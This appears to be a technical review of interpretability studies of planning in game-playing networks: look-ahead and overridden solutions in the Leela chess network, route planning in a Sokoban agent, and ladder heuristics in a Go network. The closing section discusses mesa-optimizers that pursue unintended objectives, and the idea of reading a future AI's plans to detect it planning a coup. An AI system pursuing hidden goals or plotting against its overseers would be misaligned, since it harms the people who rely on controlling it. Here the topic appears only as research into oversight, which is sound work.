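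In the current version, retitled *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann and colleagues now argue that Leela's look-ahead finds the winning move, but a learned preference for cautious chess overrides it in the last layers. They call this preference a safety prior, a term unrelated to AI safety. The new version also adds the look-ahead tests, the steering experiments and the comparison with the training target.

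### Reading a move out of every layer

All of this depends on the logit lens, which is harder to apply to T82 because, unlike most recent transformers, it rescales the residual stream $h$ after every attention or feed-forward step $F$:

$$\text{most others: } h\leftarrow h+F(\mathrm{Norm}(h))\qquad\quad \text{T82: } h\leftarrow \mathrm{Norm}(\alpha h+F(h))$$

Here $\alpha$ is a fixed number, about 2.34. $\mathrm{Norm}$ is layer normalization. It subtracts the mean $\mu$ of a square's 768 numbers from each number, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, multiplies by a learned scale $\gamma$ and adds a learned constant $\beta$. A vector taken from an early layer lacks more than 20 of these rescalings.

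Sandmann and colleagues therefore set $F$ and $\beta$ to zero in every step after the chosen layer, which leaves

$$h\leftarrow\gamma\odot\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma}$$

The factor $\alpha$ cancels because it multiplies both the numerator and the denominator. The layers are numbered from 0 to 14, so a vector from layer 5 goes through 18 of these steps, two for each of the nine remaining layers. The policy head then turns the vectors of all 64 squares into move probabilities.

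Setting $\beta$ to zero is a judgment call, because these constants might translate between the encodings of different layers or represent preferences about chess. The choice matters little, since keeping them changes the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

### How playing strength grows through the layers

With a move available from every layer, the researchers could make the layers play each other. They held a tournament between the 15 layers, the unprocessed input and a reference copy of Leela's policy, with 400 games for each pair:

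| Moves read out after | Rating |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Layer 14 (full network) | 2268 |

The rating rises at every layer, but 60% of the total gain comes from the last three. The last layer alone adds 598 points, and a player rated that much higher than an opponent should score about 97%. Between layers 5 and 10 the rating rises by only 89 points. Each layer also played other programs on Lichess, where the ratings were less regular but followed much the same pattern.

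Sandmann and colleagues divide the computation into three stages: rapid early improvement, a plateau in the middle layers and a steep rise from about layer 11 or 12. The middle layers can still do useful work during the plateau, because the lens shows only what the policy head can already use. Jenner and colleagues found that information on the squares of later moves matters most in layers 10 and 11. The steep rise begins around the layer in which L12H12 copies that information to the square of the first move. This timing is consistent with look-ahead helping, though other late computations could have the same timing.

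The ranking of moves changes much less smoothly from layer to layer than playing strength does. The researchers compared rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs of moves that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. In 10,000 positions from computer games, the ranking from a typical early layer has a slightly negative $\tau$ with the final ranking. $\tau$ stays low until about layer 12 and then climbs sharply.

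Leela's top move may change several times between layers even when its final choice is correct. In one puzzle that it solves with a knight sacrifice, the sacrifice is the top move at layer 6, with a probability of 27%. The top move at layer 9 is a queen check that loses the queen, with 49%, and at layer 12 it is a quiet rook move, with 52%. The final output gives the sacrifice 88%.

### Forgotten puzzles

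A forgotten puzzle is one whose correct first move ranks first at some middle layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues started from the same kind of Lichess puzzles as Jenner and colleagues, with lines of at least three moves. They kept puzzles where a weak network gave the first move a probability below 5% and the opponent's reply a probability above 70%. To exclude puzzles that Leela could not finish, they also required it to give each of its own later moves more than 50% once it reached that position.

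The search produced 8,648 forgotten puzzles. For comparison, the researchers used similar filters to collect 23,601 puzzles that Leela solves. Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, meaning that the player's material balance falls below its starting value at some point in the line, and 45.6% end in checkmate.

In the researchers' main example, Black wins by taking on f1 with the queen, which forces checkmate. Every other move leaves Black clearly losing. Leela's probabilities develop as follows:

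| Move | Layer 0 | Layer 6 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes f1 (wins) | 45.7% | 47.9% | 60.3% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
| Queen takes h2 | 23.8% | 31.0% | 23.3% | 3.3% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| Queen to c8 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 37.0% |
| Queen to d7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 7.4% | 24.7% |

The winning capture is already the top-ranked move after layer 0. Leela has exchanged information between squares only once by then, so this more likely reflects a general bias toward captures than a calculation. A losing queen capture on h2 also scores well. At layer 12, however, the winning capture jumps to 88% and the losing one almost disappears, which looks much more like the result of calculation. The probability then shifts from the winning capture to two queen retreats.

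A puzzle counts as forgotten if the right move leads at any middle layer, so the set includes puzzles where it leads only at an early layer. With so many readings per puzzle, some will be right by luck. The set also includes near ties, such as a puzzle where a queen sacrifice that mates in two ends with 35.99% and a pawn move with 36.12%. The best evidence that the right move is often a serious candidate is that it leads late in the network, in 43.7% of forgotten puzzles after layer 13 and in 63.4% just before the last feed-forward step.

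The last feed-forward step must account for the remaining loss, because by definition none of these puzzles is solved after it. The last attention step improved the results, but the feed-forward step more than reversed that improvement. The feed-forward step processes each square separately, so the information it uses to demote the right move has already reached the squares of the competing moves.

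The last layer still turns more wrong answers into right ones than the reverse. In 76.7% of the puzzles that Leela solves, the right move already ranks first after layer 13. The last layer moves it into first place in the rest, about 5,500 puzzles, and out of first place in about 3,800 of the forgotten ones.

Sandmann and colleagues found the same gap between puzzles solved at some layer and puzzles solved at the final layer in every Leela network they examined, including narrower networks and some with 10 layers. They ran the causal experiments only on T82.

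### Repeating the look-ahead tests

Leela may forget these puzzles because it never looked ahead in them, in which case it has no look-ahead to override. To check, the researchers repeated the patching, ablation and probing experiments of Jenner and colleagues, with a few changes. In the original experiments, the altered board had to reduce the probability of the right move to below 10%. In forgotten puzzles that probability is often below 10% already, so the alteration instead had to lower the move's log odds by at least 1.

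Patching the target squares of later moves again had a much larger effect than patching most other squares. The researchers counted look-ahead as present in a puzzle if patching the 3rd move's target square had a larger effect than 95% of the patches to random squares. This was true in 85.9% of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles they could use.

The attention head L12H12 also behaves much as it does in solved puzzles. Cutting its single connection from the target square of the 3rd move to that of the 1st lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of forgotten puzzles. In 61.6% of forgotten puzzles, cutting this connection had a larger effect than cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together. In the main example, it lowered the probability of the queen capture from 5.8% to 1.0%. So the information from L12H12 still raises the right move's probability in the final output,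 but not enough for Leela to play it.

A more direct experiment asks whether the middle layers prefer the right move *because of* the later moves. The researchers took 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the right move was on top after layer 13, and read out the move there after each intervention:

| Intervention | Right move no longer on top |
|---|---|
| Cut the L12H12 connection between the 3rd and 1st moves | 29.9% |
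| Cut the other 4,095 connections in L12H12 | 9.8% |
| Cut the L12H12 connection and the same one in L13H3 | 44.4% |
| Cut the strongest other connection in each of the two heads | 7.5% |

This is the strongest evidence in the study that look-ahead produced some of the abandoned solutions. In more than half of the puzzles, the right move still ranks first without the two connections. Sandmann and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because the information may also travel by other routes. Heuristics may also be enough to rank the move first in some of these puzzles, as the early layers of the main example suggest. The right move often leads only narrowly, with a median probability of 39%, so a modest effect can displace it.

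Probes predicted the 3rd move with up to 79% accuracy on forgotten puzzles and 90% on solved ones. Part of the gap is not due to what Leela has learned, because probes on a network with random weights also did worse on the forgotten puzzles. The probe received the right first move, since Leela's own choice is wrong in these puzzles. The result therefore shows that the activations contain the continuation of the winning line, but they may also contain the continuation of the move Leela plays.

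### Whether Leela evaluates these positions as winning

In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, Leela's value head rates the position after the right move above the positions after all other legal moves. This comparison requires a separate run of the network on each new position, so it does not show that the answer is available when the network runs only on the original position. In the main example, the value head gives Black a 1.4% chance of winning before the queen takes on f1 and a 99.8% chance afterwards.

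The averages show the same pattern less starkly:

| Puzzles | Chance of winning before the move | After the right move |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 21.6% | 75.6% |
| Solved | 63.0% | 88.6% |

Sandmann and colleagues explain that the value head predicts the results of games, which depend on the moves that follow. The value of a position should therefore equal the average value of the positions after each move, weighted by the probability of playing that move:

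$$V(s)=\sum_m \pi(m)\,V(s\to m)$$

For the forgotten puzzles, the right-hand side gives a 23.0% chance of winning, close to the 21.6% that the value head predicts. The winning move has an average probability of 16.9% and accounts for more than half of that 23.0%. The policy and value heads are thus consistent with each other, and the value head predicts a low chance of winning because Leela is unlikely to play the winning move.

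The low evaluation suggests that Leela represents the winning line as one candidate and gives it too little weight, rather than establishing the win and then discarding it. But the value head takes only the final vectors as input, so if the last layers override the solution, it could be missing from the output of both heads. Applying the lens to the value head would help distinguish these possibilities. If the network has already computed the checkmate by layer 12, where the queen capture has 88%, the value head should predict a win there.

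### Measuring what each layer prefers

In 68.3% of forgotten puzzles, Leela replaces the right move with a quiet one (not a capture, check or sacrifice), so the researchers suspected a preference for safe play. To measure it, they used the hand-written evaluation terms of Stockfish 8, which McGrath and colleagues had used to probe AlphaZero. They calculated how each layer's preferred moves would change each term, rather than training probes.

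For a concept $c$ and a move $m$, let $\Delta c_m$ be the value of the term after the move minus its value before. The concept preference of layer $\ell$ is the average change, weighted by the layer's move probabilities $\pi_\ell$:

$$\Delta c_\ell=\sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\Delta c_m$$

Suppose a layer gives 60% probability to a move that improves the king's safety by 20 points and 40% to one that reduces it by 10. Its preference for king safety is then $0.6\times 20-0.4\times 10=8$.

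The researchers computed this for 10,000 positions from computer games and focused on four concepts: the safety of the player's own king, the vulnerability of the enemy king, the player's threats and the opponent's threats. Early and middle layers favor attacking moves. From about layer 11, Leela's preference for these moves declines, and it increasingly favors moves that protect its own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

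This shift happens in the same layers in which Leela's rating doubles, so it may improve play in ordinary positions, where attacks that leave a piece undefended usually fail. The measure also covers only one move ahead, so it can't always distinguish a sound sacrifice from a blunder. Both leave a piece for the opponent to take and can change Stockfish's terms in exactly the same way, and they differ only in what happens on the following moves. Generally avoiding such moves would help Leela in most games but hurt it in puzzles.

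### Steering Leela away from caution

The correlation between the late layers and caution doesn't show that caution costs Leela the puzzles. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues changed the activations in a direction that makes the final output less cautious. They calculated how the full network's concept preference $\Delta c_L$ responds to a small change in the activations after layer $\ell$, and averaged this gradient over all squares of 10,000 positions from ordinary games. The result is a single direction $\hat v$ of 768 numbers for each concept and layer. They then ran Leela on puzzles with

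$$h'_\ell=h_\ell+\alpha\,\bar n_\ell\,\hat v$$

on every square, where $\bar n_\ell$ is the average length of the vectors at that layer. Here $\alpha$ is the strength of the steering, not the constant from the normalization. At $\alpha=-0.5$, the added vector is half as long as a typical activation and points away from the concept.

The best setting reduced the weight Leela gave to the opponent's threats and was applied after layer 13, just before the last layer. It raised the solve rate on 10,000 general puzzles from 88.6% to 92.4%, counting a puzzle as solved only if the whole line was right. The researchers chose the strength on a random half of the puzzles and measured the solve rate on the other half, repeating this 200 times, so picking the best result doesn't explain the gain. When they also chose the concept and the layer this way, they got the same combination in 180 of the 200 splits.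 Random directions helped much less.

With the strength fixed at −0.5, Leela solved 519 more puzzles with steering but failed 129 that it had solved without it. Of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, 53 also appeared among the general ones and were removed. Steering at the same strength recovered 71.7% of the rest. Putting more weight on Leela's own threats or on the enemy king's vulnerability also helped. Putting less weight on the safety of Leela's own king helped too, but only in the last layers.

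Steering as early as layer 2 worked almost as well, reaching 92.1%. It still worked mainly by changing what the last layer does, rather than by helping the middle layers find better solutions. In the 240 forgotten puzzles that early steering recovered, the probability of the right move, measured with the lens, stayed close to its normal course through the middle layers. About three quarters of the gain arose in the last layer, which now lowered that probability in only 32% of these puzzles.

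### The training target and the cost to the engine

The searches that Leela learned to imitate would find nearly all of these moves, so gaps in those searches probably don't explain why Leela drops them. The researchers ran the self-play search on every forgotten puzzle, using the settings of the run that generated T82's training data. On average, the resulting target puts 93.1% of its weight on the right move, and the right move gets the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles.

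Sandmann and colleagues also measured how far each layer's probabilities are from this target, using the same loss as in training. The output of layer 13 is closer to the target than the final output is in 77.5% of forgotten puzzles, but in only 7.3% of solved ones. They conclude that the network is at fault, not the training objective. These positions probably never came up in training, so Leela had to generalize from others, and it applied a preference that suits most positions to some where it is wrong.

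The conclusion is reasonable, but T82 learned from searches with an earlier Leela network, while the new targets come from searches with a current one. The earlier searches may have found fewer of these moves, in which case some of the caution could come from the targets T82 learned from.

When Leela plays with its search program, the search repairs most of the damage. The researchers compared the normal engine with a version that takes its move probabilities from layer 13 and leaves everything else unchanged. The table gives the share of puzzles in which the engine plays the right first move:

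| Positions evaluated | Forgotten, final layer | Forgotten, layer 13 | Solved, final layer | Solved, layer 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% | 100.0% | 76.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% | 99.98% | 98.6% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% | >99.99% | 99.6% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% | >99.99% | 99.9% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% | 100.0% | 99.97% |

The search takes longer to try a winning move with a low probability, but once it does, the value head usually rates the new position highly and the move gets more visits. The last layer therefore delays the solution of forgotten puzzles but seldom prevents it. At 800 evaluations, still a small search, the last layer reduces the share of puzzles the engine solves by less than one percentage point.

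### Recovered calculation or a better-suited preference

Sandmann and colleagues conclude more generally that a learned algorithm need not determine a network's output, and they cite reports of related overrides in language models. The look-ahead tests support this conclusion for Leela even without the steering experiments. In many forgotten puzzles, information about later moves raises the probability of the right move but Leela still plays another, so a researcher who had found only L12H12 would have predicted the wrong move.

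The more specific claim, that safety priors override finished solutions, depends mainly on steering, but steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved. In the general set, it recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles. Together with the 519 gains, these percentages imply that about 280 of the gains were forgotten puzzles. The other 240 or so, nearly half, were puzzles in which no layer had ranked the right move first.

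Some of those 240 solutions may still come from look-ahead. The lens shows only whether the right move was ranked first, and a middle layer could have computed much of the line while ranking the move second. But the simpler explanation is that steering makes Leela more aggressive and that aggressive play helps solve puzzles. The first move of the solution is a capture, a check or a sacrifice in 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, so preferring such moves would help even a player who knew only that the position was a puzzle.

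The researchers considered a version of this objection, that a concept like the opponent's threats merely marks certain types of move. They measured how well each of 31 concepts separates captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves from the other candidates. Concepts that separate them better also tend to steer better, but the correlations are moderate (0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles and 0.37 for the general solve rate). The opponent's threats, the player's threats and the enemy king's vulnerability all steer better than their link with move types predicts, by 1.7 to 3.2 times the typical deviation. So steering isn't just a preference for captures or checks, but it could still be a broader preference for risk, which a test of one move type at a time would not rule out.

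The early-steering result is also inconclusive. It shows that the change takes place in the last layer, but a last layer that gave risky moves more weight would also stop demoting sacrifices. The 129 losses are small compared with the gains on puzzles, where a bold move is nearly always right. In ordinary games, the same setting might lose far more than it gains, and a tournament between the steered and normal networks would measure this.

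Two further experiments could test whether steering lets Leela use look-ahead it has already computed or only makes it more likely to play sacrifices. The first would steer Leela on the altered boards from the patching experiments, where the same sacrifice fails. If steering lets Leela use its look-ahead, it should play the sacrifice on the original board and still avoid it on the altered one. If steering only makes sacrifices more likely, Leela should play the sacrifice more often on both. The second experiment would cut the connections in L12H12 and L13H3 while steering. Solutions that depend on look-ahead should then disappear again, while those that come from a general preference for sacrifices should remain.

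## Planning in networks that play Sokoban and Go

Researchers know some of the parts that Leela uses to find a winning line, but not the procedure that connects them. They know much more about the procedure in a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, which stores a route for each box, extends it square by square from both ends and abandons routes that run into walls. By contrast, a strong Go network seems to evaluate one kind of long forced sequence without working through its moves.

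### Sokoban and its recurrent network

In Sokoban, an agent moves around a grid with walls and pushes boxes onto target squares. It cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The levels in these studies have an 8-by-8 playing area, four boxes and four targets.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues introduced the network's design in *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019). They built in no planning procedure. They trained the network by model-free reinforcement learning, so it learned from rewards which actions work, without a separate model that predicts their effects. Unlike Leela, it had no search results to imitate.

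The network has three layers, each of which keeps 32 numbers for every square. Before each action, it runs through all three layers three times using the same weights, for a total of nine layers of computation. Each run through the three layers is called a tick. The network is recurrent, meaning that it carries its internal state over between ticks and between actions. Each layer updates a square mainly from the 3-by-3 block around it, so detailed information travels about one square per layer.

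Recurrent networks that play Sokoban solve more levels if researchers give them extra time to compute before their first action. According to *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), this benefit appears within the first 70 million steps of training. It then grows on hard levels and shrinks on medium ones, perhaps because the network can by then solve those without the extra time. The improvement suggests that the networks plan, but other kinds of repeated computation could also explain it.

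### Reading and editing the plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked directly for an agent's plan. They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and acts on the result.

Linear probes were trained to predict two things about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either answer can also be "never". The labels come from what the agent does in the rest of the level. Each probe takes only the network's 32 activations for one square as input and has just 160 weights, yet it does far better than a probe on the raw board. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to the input helps little, so the network seems to store each part of the plan at the square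 it concerns.

The probes' predictions form connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows on the board. The routes grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often several at a time. In one level, the network first routes a box through a corridor to the nearest target. This route would block the corridor and cut the agent off from another box, and within a few ticks the network replaces it with a longer one that avoids the problem. In other levels, the network first routes two boxes to the same target, then reroutes one of them to a different target. Bush and colleagues present these revisions as evidence that the network evaluates its plans. They designed the levels by hand to make the plans easy to see, so the examples don't show how often the network revises its plans this way.

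Two measurements support the examples. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, the plan read by the probes predicted its later behaviour increasingly well over the 15 extra ticks. They also built levels in which the obvious first push puts a box on a target but blocks the entrance to a corridor that has another box at its far end. The corridors had four lengths, from 2 to 14 squares. The agent needed no waiting steps to solve at least half of the levels with the shortest corridors, then one, two and three steps as the corridors got longer.

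I find this test more informative than the composed chess problems, because the levels differ almost only in how far away the relevant fact is. It doesn't fully establish that the network searches, because any computation that spreads along the corridor one square at a time would take longer in a longer corridor, whether or not it compared alternatives.

Bush and colleagues then edited the plan. They built 200 levels with a short and a long path for the agent, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. Left alone, the agent chooses the short one. On the squares of the short route, the researchers added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations, and at the start of the long route they added the vector for the direction it takes. An edit succeeded only if the agent went on to solve the level by the long route:

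| Layer edited | Agent's path: probe vectors | Agent's path: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors had similar lengths to the real ones, and their success varied widely between sets. They probably worked as often as they did because disturbing the short route can be enough to make the agent leave it. The interventions were less successful without the "never" edits, particularly for the agent's own path, so part of the effect comes from closing the short route rather than inserting the long one.

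A further experiment avoids this problem by changing a later move in the agent's plan and seeing the first move change to suit it. Researchers have not managed this with Leela. The experiment uses 200 levels with a corridor that the agent blocks by mistake, none of which it solves without waiting. The researchers marked the square at the corridor's entrance with the direction in which the agent would later step through it, and left the plan for the box unchanged. At the second layer, this edit was highly successful in getting the agent to push the box out of the way first and solve the level. Because the edit improved the agent's play, the result is hard to explain as damage to the network.

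### How the network extends a route

Probes can detect the plan but don't show how the network produces it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined the weights of another network of the same design. Each of its three layers has 32 numbers for every square, one per channel, and the researchers inspected all 96 channels. In 20 of them, a high value on a square means the agent will push a box from there in a particular direction, such as right. Another 10 do the same for the agent's own movements, and 29 combine several directions. The researchers call these 59 channels "path channels".

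To test the labels, the researchers erased what a channel had stored from earlier steps but let the network recompute it from the latest view of the board. Doing this to all the path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing it to the other 37 channels reduced the share by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for 37 randomly chosen path channels. In a second test, the researchers edited channels to make the agent take a different next action. This worked 86.3% of the time for the box channels and 53.2% for the agent channels. The agent channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test did not exclude moments when it was.

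Since each channel has a meaning, so do the weights between channels. A convolution kernel is the small grid of weights by which a layer computes a square's new value from the squares around it. Let $R_{x,y}$ be the "push right" value at column $x$ and row $y$, with rows counted downwards, and let $D_{x,y}$ be the "push down" value. Leaving out the network's gates, the other directions and the signals that start a route, the update is roughly

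$$R_{x,y}\leftarrow a\,R_{x-1,y}+b\,R_{x+1,y}+c\,D_{x,y-1}-k\,D_{x,y}-w_{x,y}$$

The term with $a$ extends a route forwards, because a box pushed right from the square on the left arrives here and can continue. The term with $b$ extends it backwards, because a box must reach the next square before it can leave it. The term with $c$ allows a turn, because a box pushed down from the square above also arrives here. Turns have smaller weights than straight extensions, so routes go straight where they can. The term with $k$ makes different directions on the same square compete, and $w$ is a negative signal from walls and other places where a route must stop.

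### A small example

Suppose that a box stands in the top left corner of an open 3-by-3 area within a larger level, and its target is in the bottom right corner. Call the columns A to C and the rows 1 to 3 from the top, so the box is on A1 and the target on C3. In idealised form, the plan grows like this:

| Stage | Growing from the box | Growing from the target |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A1 down, A1 right | B3 right, C2 down |
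| One extension | A2 down, B1 right | A3 right, C1 down |

The pieces now join into two routes. A box pushed down from A2 lands on A3, where the plan already has a push to the right, and this completes the route down, down, right, right. The other pieces form the route right, right, down, down.

Both routes begin on A1, where "down" and "right" suppress each other. The network's weights make "down" reinforce itself slightly more than "right" does, so the route that starts with "down" remains and the other fades. After the agent pushes the box to A2, the new view of the board clears the arrow on A1.

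Taufeeque and colleagues observed this competition in a level with two equally good routes, where the network settled on one during its second step. When they set the kernels between "down" and "right" to zero, both routes stayed active. This is direct evidence that the routes interact, which Cruz's experiments with two candidate lines could not establish for Leela.

### Dead ends and races

The extension kernels also remove routes that don't work. A wall produces a negative value, which the kernels spread back along the route just as they spread positive values. In one larger level, a route growing backwards from the target went straight on at a junction, then turned and ran into a wall. The negative value travelled back to the junction and weakened that branch until the other branch took over and met the route coming from the box. When the researchers forced the values near the wall to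 be positive, the plan went through the wall.

They repeated this test on cases from 512 levels in which part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. Making the negative value positive prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases for channels that store distant moves, but in only 48.9% for channels that store the next ten or so moves. In the second group, negative values also come from competing directions, and the test did not separate the two causes.

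The network usually takes the shorter of two routes, but it doesn't seem to measure their lengths. Taufeeque and colleagues started it with two partial routes, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each ending two squares short of the target. It chose the longer one. When they ended the longer route one square earlier, it chose the shorter one. In normal play, the shorter route tends to win because it is finished first. This is search in the sense that the network develops several alternatives and picks one, though it compares the strength of their activations rather than their lengths.

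Knowing the mechanism also helped the researchers fix a failure on boards much larger than those in training, where activations fade before a long route is complete. When they multiplied the weights that update and maintain the plan by 1.2, the network could solve zigzag levels up to 25 by 25, whereas before it had failed above 15 by 15. Larger multipliers could leave the plan stuck in a loop.

### How much of the behaviour this explains

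Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, developed similar path channels and extension kernels, and most also had the same pattern of competition. The explanation is incomplete. Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels, and they don't know how the network decides when to leave one box and work on another, which it sometimes does to save steps. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing an obstacle, can change the network's plan for no apparent reason.

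The walls and competing arrows also don't obviously explain the corridor example of Bush and colleagues, where the first route was open but would trap the agent later. The entrance-square experiment suggests that the agent's planned path can change the plan for a box at or just after the second layer, but nobody has traced how.

Taufeeque and colleagues claim that their network settles whether agentic mesa-optimizers exist. A mesa-optimizer is a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning. The evidence for internal planning is strong, but the goal is harder to identify. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the path activations to a value function, which would estimate how good each action is, yet the activations don't include the penalty for each step that the network received in training. Bush and colleagues also found that the network draws routes on boards with no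 agent, where no plan can achieve anything. That looks to me like a route-finding procedure that runs whenever there are boxes and targets. Whether it amounts to having a goal depends on how strictly one defines "goal".

### Ladders in Go

Du (2023), in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, looked for internal search in Leela Zero, an open-source Go network separate from the chess network this report calls Leela. Du studied Leela Zero without its search program. The largest version of the network has 40 blocks of convolutional layers with 256 channels and, like the chess network, learned to predict the results of MCTS.

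In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. A ladder is a sequence in which each attacking move threatens capture and leaves the defender only one way to escape. The stones zigzag across the board until they reach the edge, where the attacker captures them all. If one of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, already stands in the path, the group escapes. A beginner can learn to follow ladders, but they are notoriously difficult for Go programs. Many programs use separate code to work out whether a ladder will succeed, but Leela Zero does not.

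Du made 50 pairs of boards that differed only in whether there was a breaker. Leela Zero gave the move that continues the ladder an average probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one. She then patched activations from the boards with a breaker into runs on the boards without, and measured how much of the difference each patch reproduced:

$$\text{effect}=\frac{\ell_{\text{patched}}-\ell_{\text{no breaker}}}{\ell_{\text{breaker}}-\ell_{\text{no breaker}}}$$

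Here $\ell$ is the logarithm of the move's probability. Patching channel 118 alone in the first five blocks had an effect of 79.9%, enough to lower the move's probability from 39.7% to about 5.6%. The next most important channel had an effect of only 15.7%.

Some channels that seemed to play out the ladder had no causal role. On Du's example board, information about the breaker takes at least four blocks to reach the ladder, and the judgement is in place almost as soon as that information arrives. She concludes that Leela Zero reads ladders with simple heuristics rather than search.

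The speed alone doesn't prove this, since the Sokoban network also extends its routes about as fast as its convolutions allow. Better evidence comes from a board where Du removed the ladder by moving one stone. The network's choice of move changed completely, but channel 118 stayed nearly the same. The channel therefore seems to respond to a stone in a certain direction, whether or not a ladder is heading there. The network was also much worse at judging ladders that began shorter or longer than the two lengths Du used, which is hard to explain if it has a general procedure for following them.

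Much of the mechanism remains unknown. Du found 154 combinations of layer and channel that help form the signal in channel 118, but together they reproduced only 31.5% of the full difference. She didn't determine how the network detects the start of a ladder, or how the later blocks combine this with the signal about the breaker. Her main results cover just one of the four directions a ladder can run in, although preliminary work by two collaborators found similar early signals for the others. One reader of the post, an expert Go player, mentioned positions where Leela Zero fails to detect that a large group is about to be captured, and took them as a sign that it relies on layers of heuristics that nearly always work.

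The result is a warning for chess research, because Leela Zero responds to a stone far along a forced line, apparently without following the line. It also shows why researchers need to test whether channels that seem to simulate a line actually do.

### Repeated steps and fixed depth

The Sokoban network can extend a route by applying the same kernels again. Five waiting steps add 45 layers of computation, and the network keeps its unfinished plan throughout. Leela's T82 network passes through its 15 layers once per move, starting from the board each time. Each layer has its own weights, so if T82 followed a line one move at a time, training would have had to produce a similar step separately in several layers. The head L12H12 seems to work differently, since it can collect information from the 3rd and 5th moves at once.

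A fixed number of layers limits how long a chain of steps can be, but it doesn't rule out planning. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban-playing ResNet, a convolutional network without this kind of recurrence. The limit does make Leela harder to test, because researchers can't give it more time on a hard puzzle and see whether it finds a longer line. They therefore have no direct counterpart to the corridor experiment.

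Sokoban also differs from chess in that the targets are marked on the board, so a network can work backwards from them immediately. In the puzzle with the knight sacrifice, the input doesn't mark h4 as the square where the rook will give mate, so Leela would have to find that square before working backwards from it.

The main difference between Sokoban and chess is that Sokoban has no opponent. A route for a box needs only one sequence of pushes that works, whereas a winning line in chess has to work against every reply. Joining a start to a finish would not be enough in chess, because a single good defence should rule out the whole line. The puzzles used to study Leela mostly leave the opponent one obvious reply, so they are more like Sokoban than most chess positions are.

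## What carries over to language models

Much of the interest in planning by chess networks comes from a worry about mesa-optimizers, which Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues set out in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). A network that searches internally for ways to achieve an objective might have learned an objective its developers didn't intend. Jenner and colleagues suggest that Leela or a similar network might let researchers study this risk on a small scale.

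### Jenner's own verdict

In the forum post announcing the results, Jenner calls them scientifically interesting but "only mildly useful for AI safety". He was speaking for himself and not his co-authors. He attributes about 35% of his motivation to gaining experience with "high-level" interpretability, which tries to work out what complex algorithm a network uses without tracing every detail. Another 10% was to get a simple but real example of learned search, and 10% was to find out whether such search arises without anyone designing for it. Much of the rest was because the project seemed fun and would build his skills.

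His main reason for the low rating is that safety researchers usually worry about search guided by an explicitly represented objective, which is part of how Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer. Some ideas for controlling such a system involve replacing its goal, which is possible only if the network stores the goal somewhere researchers can edit it. Jenner didn't look for a stored goal in Leela and thinks one is unlikely to exist. A network can look ahead using rules specific to chess, such as rules for finding mating squares, without representing the aim of winning anywhere, and researchers then couldn't make it play to lose by editing one stored goal.

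He also doubts that a vague picture of a network's algorithm would directly help with safety. Researchers looking for a particular safety-relevant part of a network could probably find it more easily with probes.

A reader replied that look-ahead could matter even without a stored goal, because researchers who could read the later actions that justify a future AI system's current one might detect that it was planning a coup. Jenner agreed that an explicit objective might matter less than his post implied, but he doubted that the chess results would lead to a way of doing this. Chess has simple states and actions that are known exactly, and the researchers had good reason to believe they knew which line Leela was considering. With a more general system, they might not have a single example in which they knew for certain why it acted as it did.

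Jenner added that the results wouldn't show whether Leela is "trying" to win or pursuing another objective that usually coincides with winning. This seems the most serious limitation, since learned optimization is worrying because of that kind of mismatch. In the interview with Filan, he called the chess findings "unusually clean" and suspected that planning in a language model might look quite different.

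### How a language model differs from Leela

Plans may be harder to find in a language model than in Leela. Leela has a vector for every square of the board from the first layer onwards, so there is an obvious place to store information about a later rook move to h4. When a language model starts a line of verse, it has no vector yet for the position of the line's last word, so it would have to store any plan for that word at tokens already in the text. It could use any of those tokens, so failing to find the plan at one of them is only weak evidence that the model has no plan.

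A language model that reads from left to right could still choose a later word early and store it in the vectors for the existing text. But it could not do this with a head like the chess network's L12H12, which reads from the later move's square, because the model cannot attend to the future word's position.

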